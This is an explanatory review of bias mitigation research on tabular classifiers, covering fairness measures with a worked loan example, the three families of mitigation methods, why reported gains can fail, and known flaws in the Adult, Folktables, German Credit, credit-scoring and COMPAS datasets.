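# Bias mitigation on standard credit, criminal justice and health datasets: reported gains and their reliability

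## How a fairness gain is measured on a table of people

Bias mitigation is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make automated predictions about people less unequal between groups, such as women and men. Most of it concerns classifiers, programs that predict which of two classes each case belongs to, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or default, or whether a defendant will reoffend. Classifiers learn from past records, and if those records reflect discrimination, a classifier can reproduce it. Since around 2010, researchers have proposed many remedies and tested them mostly on a handful of public datasets about income, credit, criminal justice and health care. These datasets are tabular, with one row per person or per decision. Some papers report large reductions in unfairness on them, and others find such reductions fragile. Judging either claim requires knowing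 how researchers measure these reductions.

### The experiment

A researcher picks one column of a table to predict, such as whether a person repaid a loan. This column is called the label. Another column holds the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that the researcher uses to group people and check for unequal treatment. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. Before training, the researcher preprocesses the data by filtering rows, merging categories, turning words into numbers and filling gaps. The researcher then splits the rows, usually at random, into a training set and a test set. A number called the seed fixes the program's random choices.

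The researcher next trains a baseline model without any mitigation, uses it to predict the test rows' labels, and computes how much its predictions differ between groups. The researcher then applies a mitigation method, which is meant to reduce this disparity, and measures the disparity again on the same test rows. The reported gain is the baseline disparity minus the disparity after mitigation.

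Kamiran and Calders (2011) gave an early example in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. On census income data, their baseline decision tree predicted a high income 16.48 percentage points more often for men than for women. One of their methods, which duplicates some training rows and drops others, cut this gap to 3.32 points but lowered accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. They altered only the training rows and tested on untouched ones. Not all researchers take this precaution. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods that also modify the test rows.

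Details of this kind made early results hard to compare. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, observed that much earlier work had bundled dataset preprocessing with the code of the method under test. Their benchmark keeps the stages separate and tests every method on the same ten random splits, with two thirds of the rows used for training. It computes many measures on each split.

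### Four measures of disparity

Suppose the test rows describe 1,000 loan applicants. Group A has 600 members, 400 of them creditworthy, and group B has 400 members, 240 of them creditworthy, so the base rates are 0.67 and 0.60. The baseline approves 260 creditworthy and 40 uncreditworthy members of A, and 120 creditworthy and 20 uncreditworthy members of B. Computing the measures requires three rates for each group.

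| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, s | 300/600 = 0.50 | 140/400 = 0.35 |
| True positive rate, TPR (approvals among the creditworthy) | 260/400 = 0.65 | 120/240 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate, FPR (approvals among the rest) | 40/200 = 0.20 | 20/160 = 0.125 |

In probability notation, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the label and G for the group, s(A) is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A), TPR(A) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) and FPR(A) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A). The four measures follow:

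- Demographic parity difference = |s(A) − s(B)| = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15
- Disparate impact ratio = s(B) / s(A) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70
- Equal opportunity difference = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15
- Equalized odds difference = the larger of |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = the larger of 0.15 and 0.075 = 0.15

A perfectly even classifier scores 0 on the differences and 1 on the ratio. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took the ratio's threshold of 0.8 from US employment guidelines. Under those guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan example, at 0.70, is below this threshold. Feldman and colleagues add that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity. Outside employment, the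 0.8 threshold is a research convention.

A ratio can also reach parity because the model flags too many people in every group. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) examined a loan-default model that flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.778 times as often as the richest. After mitigation the ratio was 0.973, but the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate.

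*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the two measures based on error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Equalized odds prevents this by comparing people with the same label across groups. However, it treats the label as correct, and a recorded outcome may itself result from discrimination.

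All four measures use only the prediction, the label and the group. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that are identical in these three respects. In one, the best score uses a trait that is tied to group membership and related to the outcome only through it. In the other, the best score uses a trait such as wealth, which does affect repayment. Any measure of this type gives the same result in both situations, so a disparity of 0.15 describes the predictions but does not show what caused the disparity.

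When there are more than two groups, some researchers compare one designated group with everybody else, while others measure the gap between the best and worst treated groups. With the second method, a very small group can determine the result.

### From disparity to gain

A mitigation method could approve more people in group B without changing any decisions for group A. The table shows two possible outcomes, one in which B's error rates equal A's and one in which the two groups' approval rates are equal.

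| | Baseline | Equal error rates | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in B (creditworthy / others) | 120 / 20 | 156 / 32 | 160 / 40 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 68.0% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

In the middle column, the gain in demographic parity difference is 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12, and the gain in equalized odds difference is 0.15, which reduces that difference to zero. Accuracy rises because the invented baseline rejected good customers in group B. Kamiran and Calders found a modest loss of accuracy, which is more usual.

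The same gain can look larger or smaller depending on how a paper states it. If a gap falls from 0.15 to 0.03, the reduction is 0.12, or 80 percent. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) gives both forms. Among the existing methods it compares, the best on demographic parity difference reduces it by 0.046, or 50.9 percent. These figures imply a starting gap of only about 0.09, which is why the percentage looks large.

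The gain also doesn't show who was made worse off to achieve it. A lender that kept group B at 140 approvals and cut group A from 300 to 228 would also reduce the approval gap to 0.03, the same gain of 0.12, but nobody in group B would be better off.

### Three families of mitigation method

Researchers classify bias mitigation methods by whether they change the training data, the training process or the model's predictions.

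Pre-training mitigation changes the training rows so that an ordinary learning program will pick up less of the disparity. Some methods relabel people or alter their attributes. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders describe, only changes how much each row counts. A row's weight is the frequency its combination of group and label would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has:

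weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Their illustration has ten job applicants. Four of the five men succeeded, and two of the five women did. Half the applicants are women and 60 percent of all applicants succeeded, so if success were independent of sex, successful women would make up 30 percent of the table. They make up only 20 percent, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Successful men get a weight of 0.75, unsuccessful men 2 and unsuccessful women 0.67. In the weighted table, both sexes have a success rate of 60 percent.

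Reweighing therefore removes the difference in base rates. If the training rows in the loan example had the same make-up as the test rows, the weights would run only from 0.90 to 1.08, because the base rates there are close. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out the effect on a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted attributes into a score called the log-odds. If there is plenty of data and the model has the right form and includes the group as an input, reweighing shifts each group's log-odds towards those of the overall base rate. For the loan applicants the shift is about −0.12 in A and +0.17 in B, enough to lift a member of B from a predicted 0.46 to the usual cut-off of 0.50. The smaller group moves further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

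Reweighing can harm the smaller group when that group has the higher base rate. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations in which the minority made up 20 percent of people and had a base rate of 13.5 percent, against 10 percent for the majority. Reweighing narrowed the gap in the share of true cases missed (equivalent to the equal opportunity difference) from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three quarters of that narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's true cases, 36.8 percent instead of 30.7 percent. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so neither accuracy nor the gap, the two figures usually reported, would have shown the harm. The simulated labels were accurate by design. Where real records undercount one group's cases, the same kind of shift could be a correction.

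The second family builds fairness into training. For instance, *Fairness Constraints* (2015) limits the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the model's decision boundary. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) states the task more generally. For demographic parity, the task is to minimize the error rate subject to |s(g) − s| ≤ c for every group g, where s is the approval rate of the whole population and c is a bound the researcher chooses.

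In the loan example, the overall rate s is 0.44, with group A 0.06 above it and group B 0.09 below. With c set to 0.02, both groups violate the constraint, B by more. The algorithm attaches a penalty to each constraint and works in rounds. In each round it trains a classifier, checks the constraints, and raises the penalties most where the violation is worst, so that rejecting a member of B is penalized more heavily in the next round. The final model is a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds and draws one at random for each prediction. If both groups finish within 0.02 of the overall rate on the training rows, the gap between them on those rows is at most 0.04, but it can be wider on test rows.

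Islam and colleagues criticise the whole family of methods for tying the user to particular models. This objection applies less to Agarwal and colleagues' method, which needs only a learning program that can penalise errors on some rows more than others. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from two classes to several.

Methods in the last family leave the trained model as it is and change how its scores are used. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.50. Lowering the cut-off for group B alone might admit 48 more people, 36 of them creditworthy, which produces the middle column of the table above. If the scores are fine-grained, one cut-off per group is always enough to equalize the true positive rates. Equalizing the false positive rates as well usually takes more, because cut-offs that match one rate seldom match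 the other. Hardt and colleagues use two cut-offs within a group, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and approving those in between at random with a fixed probability. These methods need no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision and may not be allowed to use that information.

More recently, researchers have also tried to get fair predictions from large language models by carefully choosing the prompt and its examples. In the comparison in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), the older families of methods still do better on tabular data.

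### Why the measures can conflict

A group's approval rate depends on its error rates and on its base rate b:

s = FPR + b × (TPR − FPR)

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their approval rates still differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the loan applicants that is 0.067 × 0.45 = 0.03, which is the difference that remained in the middle column. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier does no better than chance (TPR = FPR). A classifier that approved every creditworthy applicant and nobody else would still show a demographic parity difference of 0.067 here. Hardt and colleagues regarded this as a serious defect of demographic parity.

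The conflict matters less where base rates are close, because a method that improves one measure will then tend to improve the others. Friedler and colleagues found that many measures move together in practice. In the census income data that Kamiran and Calders used, however, the base rates of men and women are 19.45 percentage points apart, and the error rates of the loan example would leave an approval gap of almost 0.09. If a paper reports only one measure on such a table, it may present a method as a success when another measure would show a failure.

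### Four ways a reported gain can fail

Critics of this literature sometimes say that the gains vanish on closer inspection. That claim can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The gain may be small enough to be due to chance. On the loan table, a gain of 0.02 in demographic parity difference is eight more approvals among group B's 400 members, and a new split would put different people in the test rows. Friedler and colleagues found that results varied enough across ten splits that a result from one split is insufficient.

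Other gains are real and repeatable, but a better baseline would match them without any mitigation. Changing the cut-off alone can make a large difference. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports results for one unmitigated model on a version of the Adult income data with artificially shifted base rates. The model's demographic parity difference was 0.40 at a cut-off of about 0.22 and 0.24 at the default of 0.50. Accuracy was also higher at the default, but the gap in error rates grew from 0.28 to 0.39. A paper that used the lower cut-off for its baseline could report a gain of 0.16 in demographic parity for a method that only restored the default. Narla acknowledges a related problem in his own comparisons, where the baseline used the default cut-off but the mitigation method picked cut-offs to maximize a different kind of accuracy. The before-and-after figures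 therefore combine the effects of the mitigation and the change in cut-off.

Sometimes there was no stable disparity to remove. Narla applied group-specific thresholds to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The method narrowed the demographic parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. A large measured disparity can also depend on very few people. Narla measured the gap between the best and worst treated groups, and his criminal justice test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. On that measure, mitigation seemed to make a logistic regression worse, raising the gap from 0.545 to 0.714. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the same intervention reduced it from 0.385 to 0.187. The US employment guideline, as reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows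 for evidence from a longer period, or from similar uses elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

Finally, a gain that holds up on one dataset may not carry over to another, or to the same dataset after different preprocessing. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) tried four common methods on government data and found six significant improvements when the data were split at random, but three when they were split by time, as they would be for a model trained on past cases and applied to new ones. Preprocessing had a smaller effect in an accidental test by Narla, who ran the same law school data through two pipelines, one of which kept race among the model's inputs. Mitigation reduced the disparity from 0.351 to 0.030 in that pipeline and from 0.342 to 0.014 in the other. Both gains are large, but methods that differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 could easily rank differently in the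 two pipelines.

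## The credit and income datasets

Most tests of mitigation methods on tabular data use the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from machine learning and fairness conferences between 2014 and mid-2021. It documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which were used only once. Adult, a table of US census answers about income, was the most popular and appeared in 118 articles. COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, came second with 81, and German Credit, a table of bank loans, came third with 35. Bank Marketing appeared in 19 articles and a table of Taiwanese credit card customers in 11.

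Fabris and colleagues attribute this popularity mainly to precedent. Early and influential papers used the top three datasets, which gave later researchers a reason to test new methods on them. The datasets also have some merits, since they describe real people, include protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups. A familiar dataset also reassures readers that the researcher did not invent the data to suit the method.

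The concentration has since eased only a little. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) checked papers from two conferences held in 2023. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 of about 64 uses (20 percent), compared with 30 percent in the earlier literature. German Credit fell from 9 to 6 percent. The two samples cover different venues and tasks, which may explain part of the fall. The clearest change was the arrival of Folktables, a newer collection of US census data, which ranked second with 10 uses.

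Software engineers who work on fairness have kept closer to the old datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 studies that use Adult, 37 that use German Credit and 30 that use COMPAS. Papers from 2026 vary in their choice of datasets. *FairRF* (2026) uses those three plus Bank Marketing and a medical dataset. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and the income data from Folktables. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) moves furthest from the older datasets, with 120 main tasks from the census survey behind Folktables and 12 from older datasets.

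### What the datasets contain

The table covers the main income and credit datasets. HMDA stands for the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the US law that requires lenders to report mortgage applications.

| Dataset | Origin | Rows | Label | Usual protected attributes | Base rates | Decision behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US Current Population Survey, 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age | About 30% of men, 11% of women | None |
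| Folktables, income task | American Community Survey, 2018 | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age | 37% overall | None |
| German Credit | Bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | Borrower repaid as agreed | Age, and sex in error | 73% of over-25s, 58% of younger borrowers | Lending, but only granted loans appear |
| Taiwan credit default | Credit card customers, 2005 | 30,000 | Customer defaulted | Sex, education, marital status | 24% of men, 21% of women | None, though default matters for lending |
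| Bank Marketing | Sales calls by a Portuguese bank, 2008–2013 | 45,211 | Client opened a term deposit | Age, marital status | 12% overall | The client's own choice |
| HMDA | US mortgage applications, every year | Millions a year | Lender approved the loan | Race, ethnicity, sex | Vary by year and place | The lender's decision |

The row counts and collection periods for the older datasets come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Anyone can calculate the group base rates for German Credit and Taiwan from the public files. Papers often use fewer rows than the table gives. For Adult, removing records with missing values leaves 45,222 rows, and *Where to Intervene?* lists 47,621.

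The labels matter because the usual fairness measures count a positive prediction as a benefit. That makes sense for a loan. In Bank Marketing, a positive prediction would presumably lead to a sales call, so demographic parity would mean that the bank phones the same share of older and younger clients, and it is hard to say which group would benefit. Researchers also prepare this dataset in different ways. Simson, Fabris and Kern found seven combinations of version and protected attribute in nine papers.

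### Adult and the 50,000-dollar line

Adult's label has an even weaker link to any decision. No bank or employer acted on it, although the 2021 survey of datasets files Adult under finance. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared the dataset in the 1990s to compare machine learning programs. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived. They also note that about 7 percent of rows have missing values, that people tend to under-report income in household surveys, and that capital gains are capped at $99,999 to protect privacy.

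The income threshold was a bigger problem. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset to its source by matching its columns one at a time to the census records. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and a close match for country of origin. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people and, unlike Adult, gives each person's actual income, so they could move the threshold and see what changed.

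In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and the $50,000 threshold used in Adult was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted an income below the threshold for every woman would therefore be right about 89 percent of the time. A standard logistic regression on Adult reaches 92.7 percent accuracy for women and 91.4 percent for Black people, against 85 percent overall. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, and the reversal here comes largely from the choice of threshold.

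Ding and colleagues then tried income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each one they trained a gradient boosted decision tree, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees, and applied one mitigation method from each family. The pre-training method was *Learning Fair Representations* (LFR), which re-encodes people's attributes to hide their group. The training method came from Agarwal and colleagues, and the post-training method was Hardt and colleagues' group-specific cut-offs.

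The measured disparity and the effect of each method changed substantially with the income threshold. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than at one near $50,000. One likely reason is that a high threshold leaves few people in any group with a positive label, so a method has fewer predictions to change. If nobody earned more than the threshold, a model could predict "low income" for everyone with perfect accuracy and no disparity between groups.

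When Ding and colleagues used Agarwal and colleagues' method to enforce demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference grew steadily as the income threshold rose. It also became hard to measure at high thresholds, because the true positive rate depends only on people who earn more than the threshold. The test set had 13,755 people, of whom perhaps 500 were women earning over $50,000. At higher thresholds, the margins of error were so wide that Ding and colleagues could not meaningfully compare the methods on this measure. Gains on Adult are measured at one rather extreme threshold, and the same method might look better or worse at another.

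### Folktables

Ding and colleagues offered a remedy in Folktables, a software package that builds datasets from the American Community Survey. The survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, and recipients must answer by law. The first release had five tasks: predicting income, public health insurance coverage, a change of address, employment, and a commute of more than 20 minutes. Each task is available for all 50 states and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold so that it can replace that dataset, but researchers can choose other thresholds.

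The larger size makes small gains measurable. On the nationwide data for 2018, an unmitigated model predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for White than for Black people, with a margin of error of 0.2. LFR reduced the gap to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7 to 78.7 percent. Group-specific cut-offs reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy to 79.2 percent. LFR's gain of 1.1 points was therefore probably not due to chance, but it was small for a loss of three points of accuracy.

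The gain also depended on where the researchers applied the method. When they trained and mitigated models separately in each state and then pooled the predictions, LFR brought the gap down to 14.0 points. LFR cut the disparity by about 10 percent in some states and hardly at all in others, while group-specific cut-offs reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent in others. A model that achieved parity in the state where it was trained often lost it in another. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their disparities barely changed.

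The disparity was larger in more recent data. In the 1994 reconstruction, a model correctly identified 58.0 percent of White high earners and 46.5 percent of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. In data on 1.6 million people from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the datasets differ in more than age and the $50,000 cutoff for high earners was worth less in 2018. But it does count against the hope that more data alone will shrink disparities.

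*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* tests models that are trained on many tables before being applied to a new one. On the older datasets, including Adult and German Credit, the fairest setting improved fairness by 82 to 89 percent with a moderate reduction in predictive performance. The pattern was the same on the 120 newer census tasks.

Folktables still has some of Adult's problems. Its income label does not record a decision about the person, and all its data come from the United States. Nearly 60 percent of the 44 tabular datasets collected by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) in *Bias Begins with Data* are also from the United States. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for an open European dataset less than 25 years old whose label records a good or bad outcome for the person.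 They found only one, which covers 649 Portuguese pupils, and a model trained on it showed almost no disparity by sex on two of the common measures.

### The errors in German Credit

German Credit concerns real lending, which Fabris and colleagues consider its greatest strength. Its best-known defect is a column that combines sex and marital status. The original documentation assigned every code in that column to one sex, so researchers used it to sort borrowers into men and women. This does not work because single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), explains. The code table also leaves widows out of its female categories. Ulrike Grömping described these errors in a 2019 report.

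A researcher who follows the old documentation counts single men as women. A mitigation method can still narrow the gap between the two resulting groups, because it requires only a column with two values. But the groups mix sex with marital status, so a smaller gap between them is not evidence that women are treated more fairly.

Many researchers missed the correction or wrote before it. Simson and colleagues found in a 2024 survey that 10 of 22 papers using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender from it. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) still uses gender as the protected attribute in German Credit, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) describes gender or age as the usual choice. Legast and colleagues left the dataset out of their experiments for this reason.

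The error does not affect results for age, but those results come from small test sets. *Fairness Through Matching* tests on 200 borrowers. Only 19 percent of people in the dataset are 25 or younger, so a random test set of that size would include about 38 of them. Changing the model's prediction for one of them would move the younger group's approval rate by 2.6 percentage points.

Another column, for foreign workers, has its two codes reversed. Taken literally, it would mean that fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers were German. Fabris and colleagues point out that this error leaves numerical results unchanged, because a classifier's calculations do not depend on what the codes mean. The error can still mislead anyone interpreting the model.

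Bad loans are also heavily over-represented in the dataset, which by design has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Over-sampling defaulters can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose a bank's default rates are 4 percent in one group and 8 percent in another. A sample that includes defaulters at ten times the rate of other borrowers would show default rates of 29 and 47 percent, widening the gap from 4 points to 17. The 15-point gap between younger and older borrowers in German Credit could therefore reflect a much smaller gap among the bank's borrowers.

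Over-sampling does not change a given model's true and false positive rates on average, because each is calculated only from people with the same label. It does change the mix of good and bad loans, and with it the approval rates, the demographic parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. The values of these last two measures would therefore not hold for the bank's actual customers, even if the model worked equally well on them.

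### Missing outcomes in loan data

A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. In the example from the previous section, 67 percent of applicants in group A and 60 percent in group B were creditworthy, and the lender approved 300 people in A and 140 in B. Of those borrowers, 260 in A (87 percent) and 120 in B (86 percent) would repay. The gap in base rates would therefore be 1 point in the lender's repayment records, compared with almost 7 points among all applicants.

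The lender also turned away 260 creditworthy people, 140 in A (35 percent of the group's creditworthy members) and 120 in B (50 percent). None of them would appear in the repayment records, so a researcher who trained a new model on those records could calculate an equal opportunity difference only among people the lender had already approved. That calculation would miss the gap in rejection rates between creditworthy members of A and B, which is the worst unfairness in the example.

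German Credit contains only loans that the bank granted, so it doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The Taiwanese dataset has the same gap because its customers already had credit cards. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) cites an argument by Liu and colleagues that models trained only on accepted customers overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. Mitigation cannot recover the missing outcomes. At best, a lender could make assumptions about them or observe some of them by lending to some people it would normally refuse.

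The public mortgage data, by contrast, include refused applications but do not show whether borrowers repaid. The 1975 Act requires most US mortgage lenders to report the applications they refuse as well as those they approve, along with the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A classifier trained on these data learns to predict lenders' decisions, so its true positive rate is the share of lender-approved applications that it also approves. If lenders refused creditworthy members of one group, a model could copy every refusal and still have an equal opportunity difference of zero.

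### Mitigation and profit in credit scoring

Profit matters more to a lender than accuracy. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) criticises earlier work for testing a method on credit data without checking whether the business would stay profitable. Kozodoi and colleagues used profit as their main measure when they compared eight mitigation methods on seven credit datasets. The datasets had between 1,000 and 307,511 rows and included German Credit, the Taiwanese data and two from lenders in Britain and the Benelux countries. The protected attribute was always age, split at 25.

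The researchers set aside 40 percent of each dataset for testing and trained models on five overlapping parts of the rest. They combined each method that changes the data or the predictions with four kinds of model, which gave 140 results per method. Methods that change the training gave 35 results each. The table shows average changes relative to the unmitigated model. In the two disparity columns, a positive figure is an improvement.

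| Method | What it does | Profit | Demographic parity difference | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Changes how much each row counts | −23% | 66% | 61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters attributes that reveal the group | −11% | 5% | 5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalizes predictions that reveal the group | −4% | 12% | 9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second model that guesses the group | −14% | 9% | 3% |
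| Meta fair algorithm | Keeps a chosen rate similar across groups | −7% | −7% | −21% |
| Reject option classification | Favours the disadvantaged group in close cases | −31% | 75% | 75% |
| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts decisions to match error rates | −60% | 26% | −11% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates scores in each group | −27% | −85% | −108% |

Every method reduced profit. Reweighing and reject option classification cut disparity most, and they reduced profit by 23 and 31 percent, respectively. Platt scaling has a different goal, which is to make a given score mean the same chance of repayment in every group, so its failure on these measures is not very surprising. The result for the equalized odds processor is more worrying, because it is designed to equalize error rates and on average it made them less equal.

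Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that lenders can reduce discrimination cheaply. Based on the best combinations of profit and fairness on each dataset, they found that reducing the gap in error rates to below 0.2 cost a lender an average of 4.91 percent of profit, while removing the gap entirely cost more than 35 percent.

There are two reasons to treat the lower figure with care. The best combinations were chosen using results on the test rows, whereas a lender would have to choose a model beforehand and might do worse. The target of 0.2 is also lenient. The measure is half the absolute value of the sum of two differences between groups, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates. For the unmitigated lender in the loan example, it is (0.075 + 0.15)/2 = 0.11, which already meets the target.

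The formula can also hide a disparity because it adds the two differences before taking the absolute value. The differences cancel if one group has a higher false positive rate and a true positive rate that is lower by the same amount. A model could therefore make more mistakes of both kinds about younger borrowers and still score zero. Kozodoi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between this measure and the demographic parity difference. The two tend to move together wherever base rates are close, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that lenders need only one fairness measure.

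Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, addressed two questions that this comparison left open. They combined methods from different families, and they merged two protected attributes into one to handle both at once. An "or" rule, for instance, puts people in the merged disadvantaged group if they belong to either of the two original disadvantaged groups, and an "and" rule only if they belong to both. They reported that combinations can improve on single methods. The only real dataset they tested was German Credit, where an "and" rule makes small groups even smaller. Their printed formula for the gap in error rates also adds the difference in false negative rates, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues subtract it. If one group is treated more leniently, its false positive rate rises and its false negative rate falls, so the two differences offset each other when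 added. In the loan example, the result would be 0.04 instead of 0.11.

The profit a lender gives up for fairness also depends on how much it loses on a default. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed that a good loan earns about 27 percent of the amount lent and that a default loses about 28 percent on average, so one good loan nearly covers one default. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) assumes 10 percent interest and a 70 percent loss, so a lender needs seven good loans to cover each default. Under those assumptions, every model lost money. The unmitigated model lost $180,000, and leaving out the protected attributes reduced the loss to $154,000 and narrowed the fairness gaps. Demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity, and fairness by race more than fairness by gender.

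## The criminal justice and health care datasets

Lenders never see how the people they refused would have repaid, and courts and hospitals also lack information about outcomes. A court may know that police arrested a defendant again without knowing whether the defendant committed another crime. A hospital knows how much care a patient received, but not how much the patient needed. These gaps affect COMPAS and MEPS, the best-known criminal justice and health datasets in this research, because researchers use the recorded outcome as the label.

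### COMPAS and its versions

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that some US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, obtained the scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The journalists then matched the scores to public criminal records by name and date of birth, as Fabris and colleagues describe.

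The full COMPAS file covers 11,757 people awaiting trial. Researchers mostly use a smaller file of 7,214 people, which ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Its label records whether police arrested the person for a new crime in that time. Mitigation papers usually ignore the COMPAS score and train their own classifiers to predict this label from attributes such as age, the current charge and earlier offences. The usual protected attribute is race. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that the rearrest rate in the smaller file is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

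ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, 44.8 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same thing in both groups, because among people with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. When rearrest rates differ between groups, as they did here, an imperfect score generally cannot produce equal results on both measures. The dispute led to much of the early research on fairness measures.

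Several versions of the file have just over 6,000 rows, and they are easy to confuse. ProPublica's analysis dropped people screened more than 30 days before or after their arrest, along with a few others, which leaves the 6,172 rows that Narla uses. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports 6,150 rows. That is exactly the number of Black and white defendants in the unfiltered file (3,696 and 2,454), so this version probably drops all other racial groups and does not apply ProPublica's filter. Simson and colleagues found that studies in this field often drop or merge the smaller racial groups.

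### The sampling error

ProPublica collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so its two-year recidivism file should include only people screened by April 1, 2014, who could be followed for the full two years. Barenstein plotted the screening dates and found 998 people screened after that date, all of whom had a new arrest. ProPublica had kept anyone it could follow for two years and anyone with a new arrest within two years. For example, if two people were screened in October 2014 and only one was arrested again, in January 2015, ProPublica kept that person and dropped the other.

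Barenstein removed the 998 people and recalculated the main figures.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrest rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrest rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Rearrest rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| New arrests among people with medium or high scores | 61% | 52% |
| False positive rate of the score | 32.3% | 32.3% |

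As with the extra defaulters in German Credit, the surplus affects the base rates far more than the error rates. The correction removed only people with new arrests, and 62 percent of the 998 people it removed had a medium or high score, compared with 63 percent of the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding about error rates therefore still holds after the correction. Barenstein thought the error might have limited practical importance.

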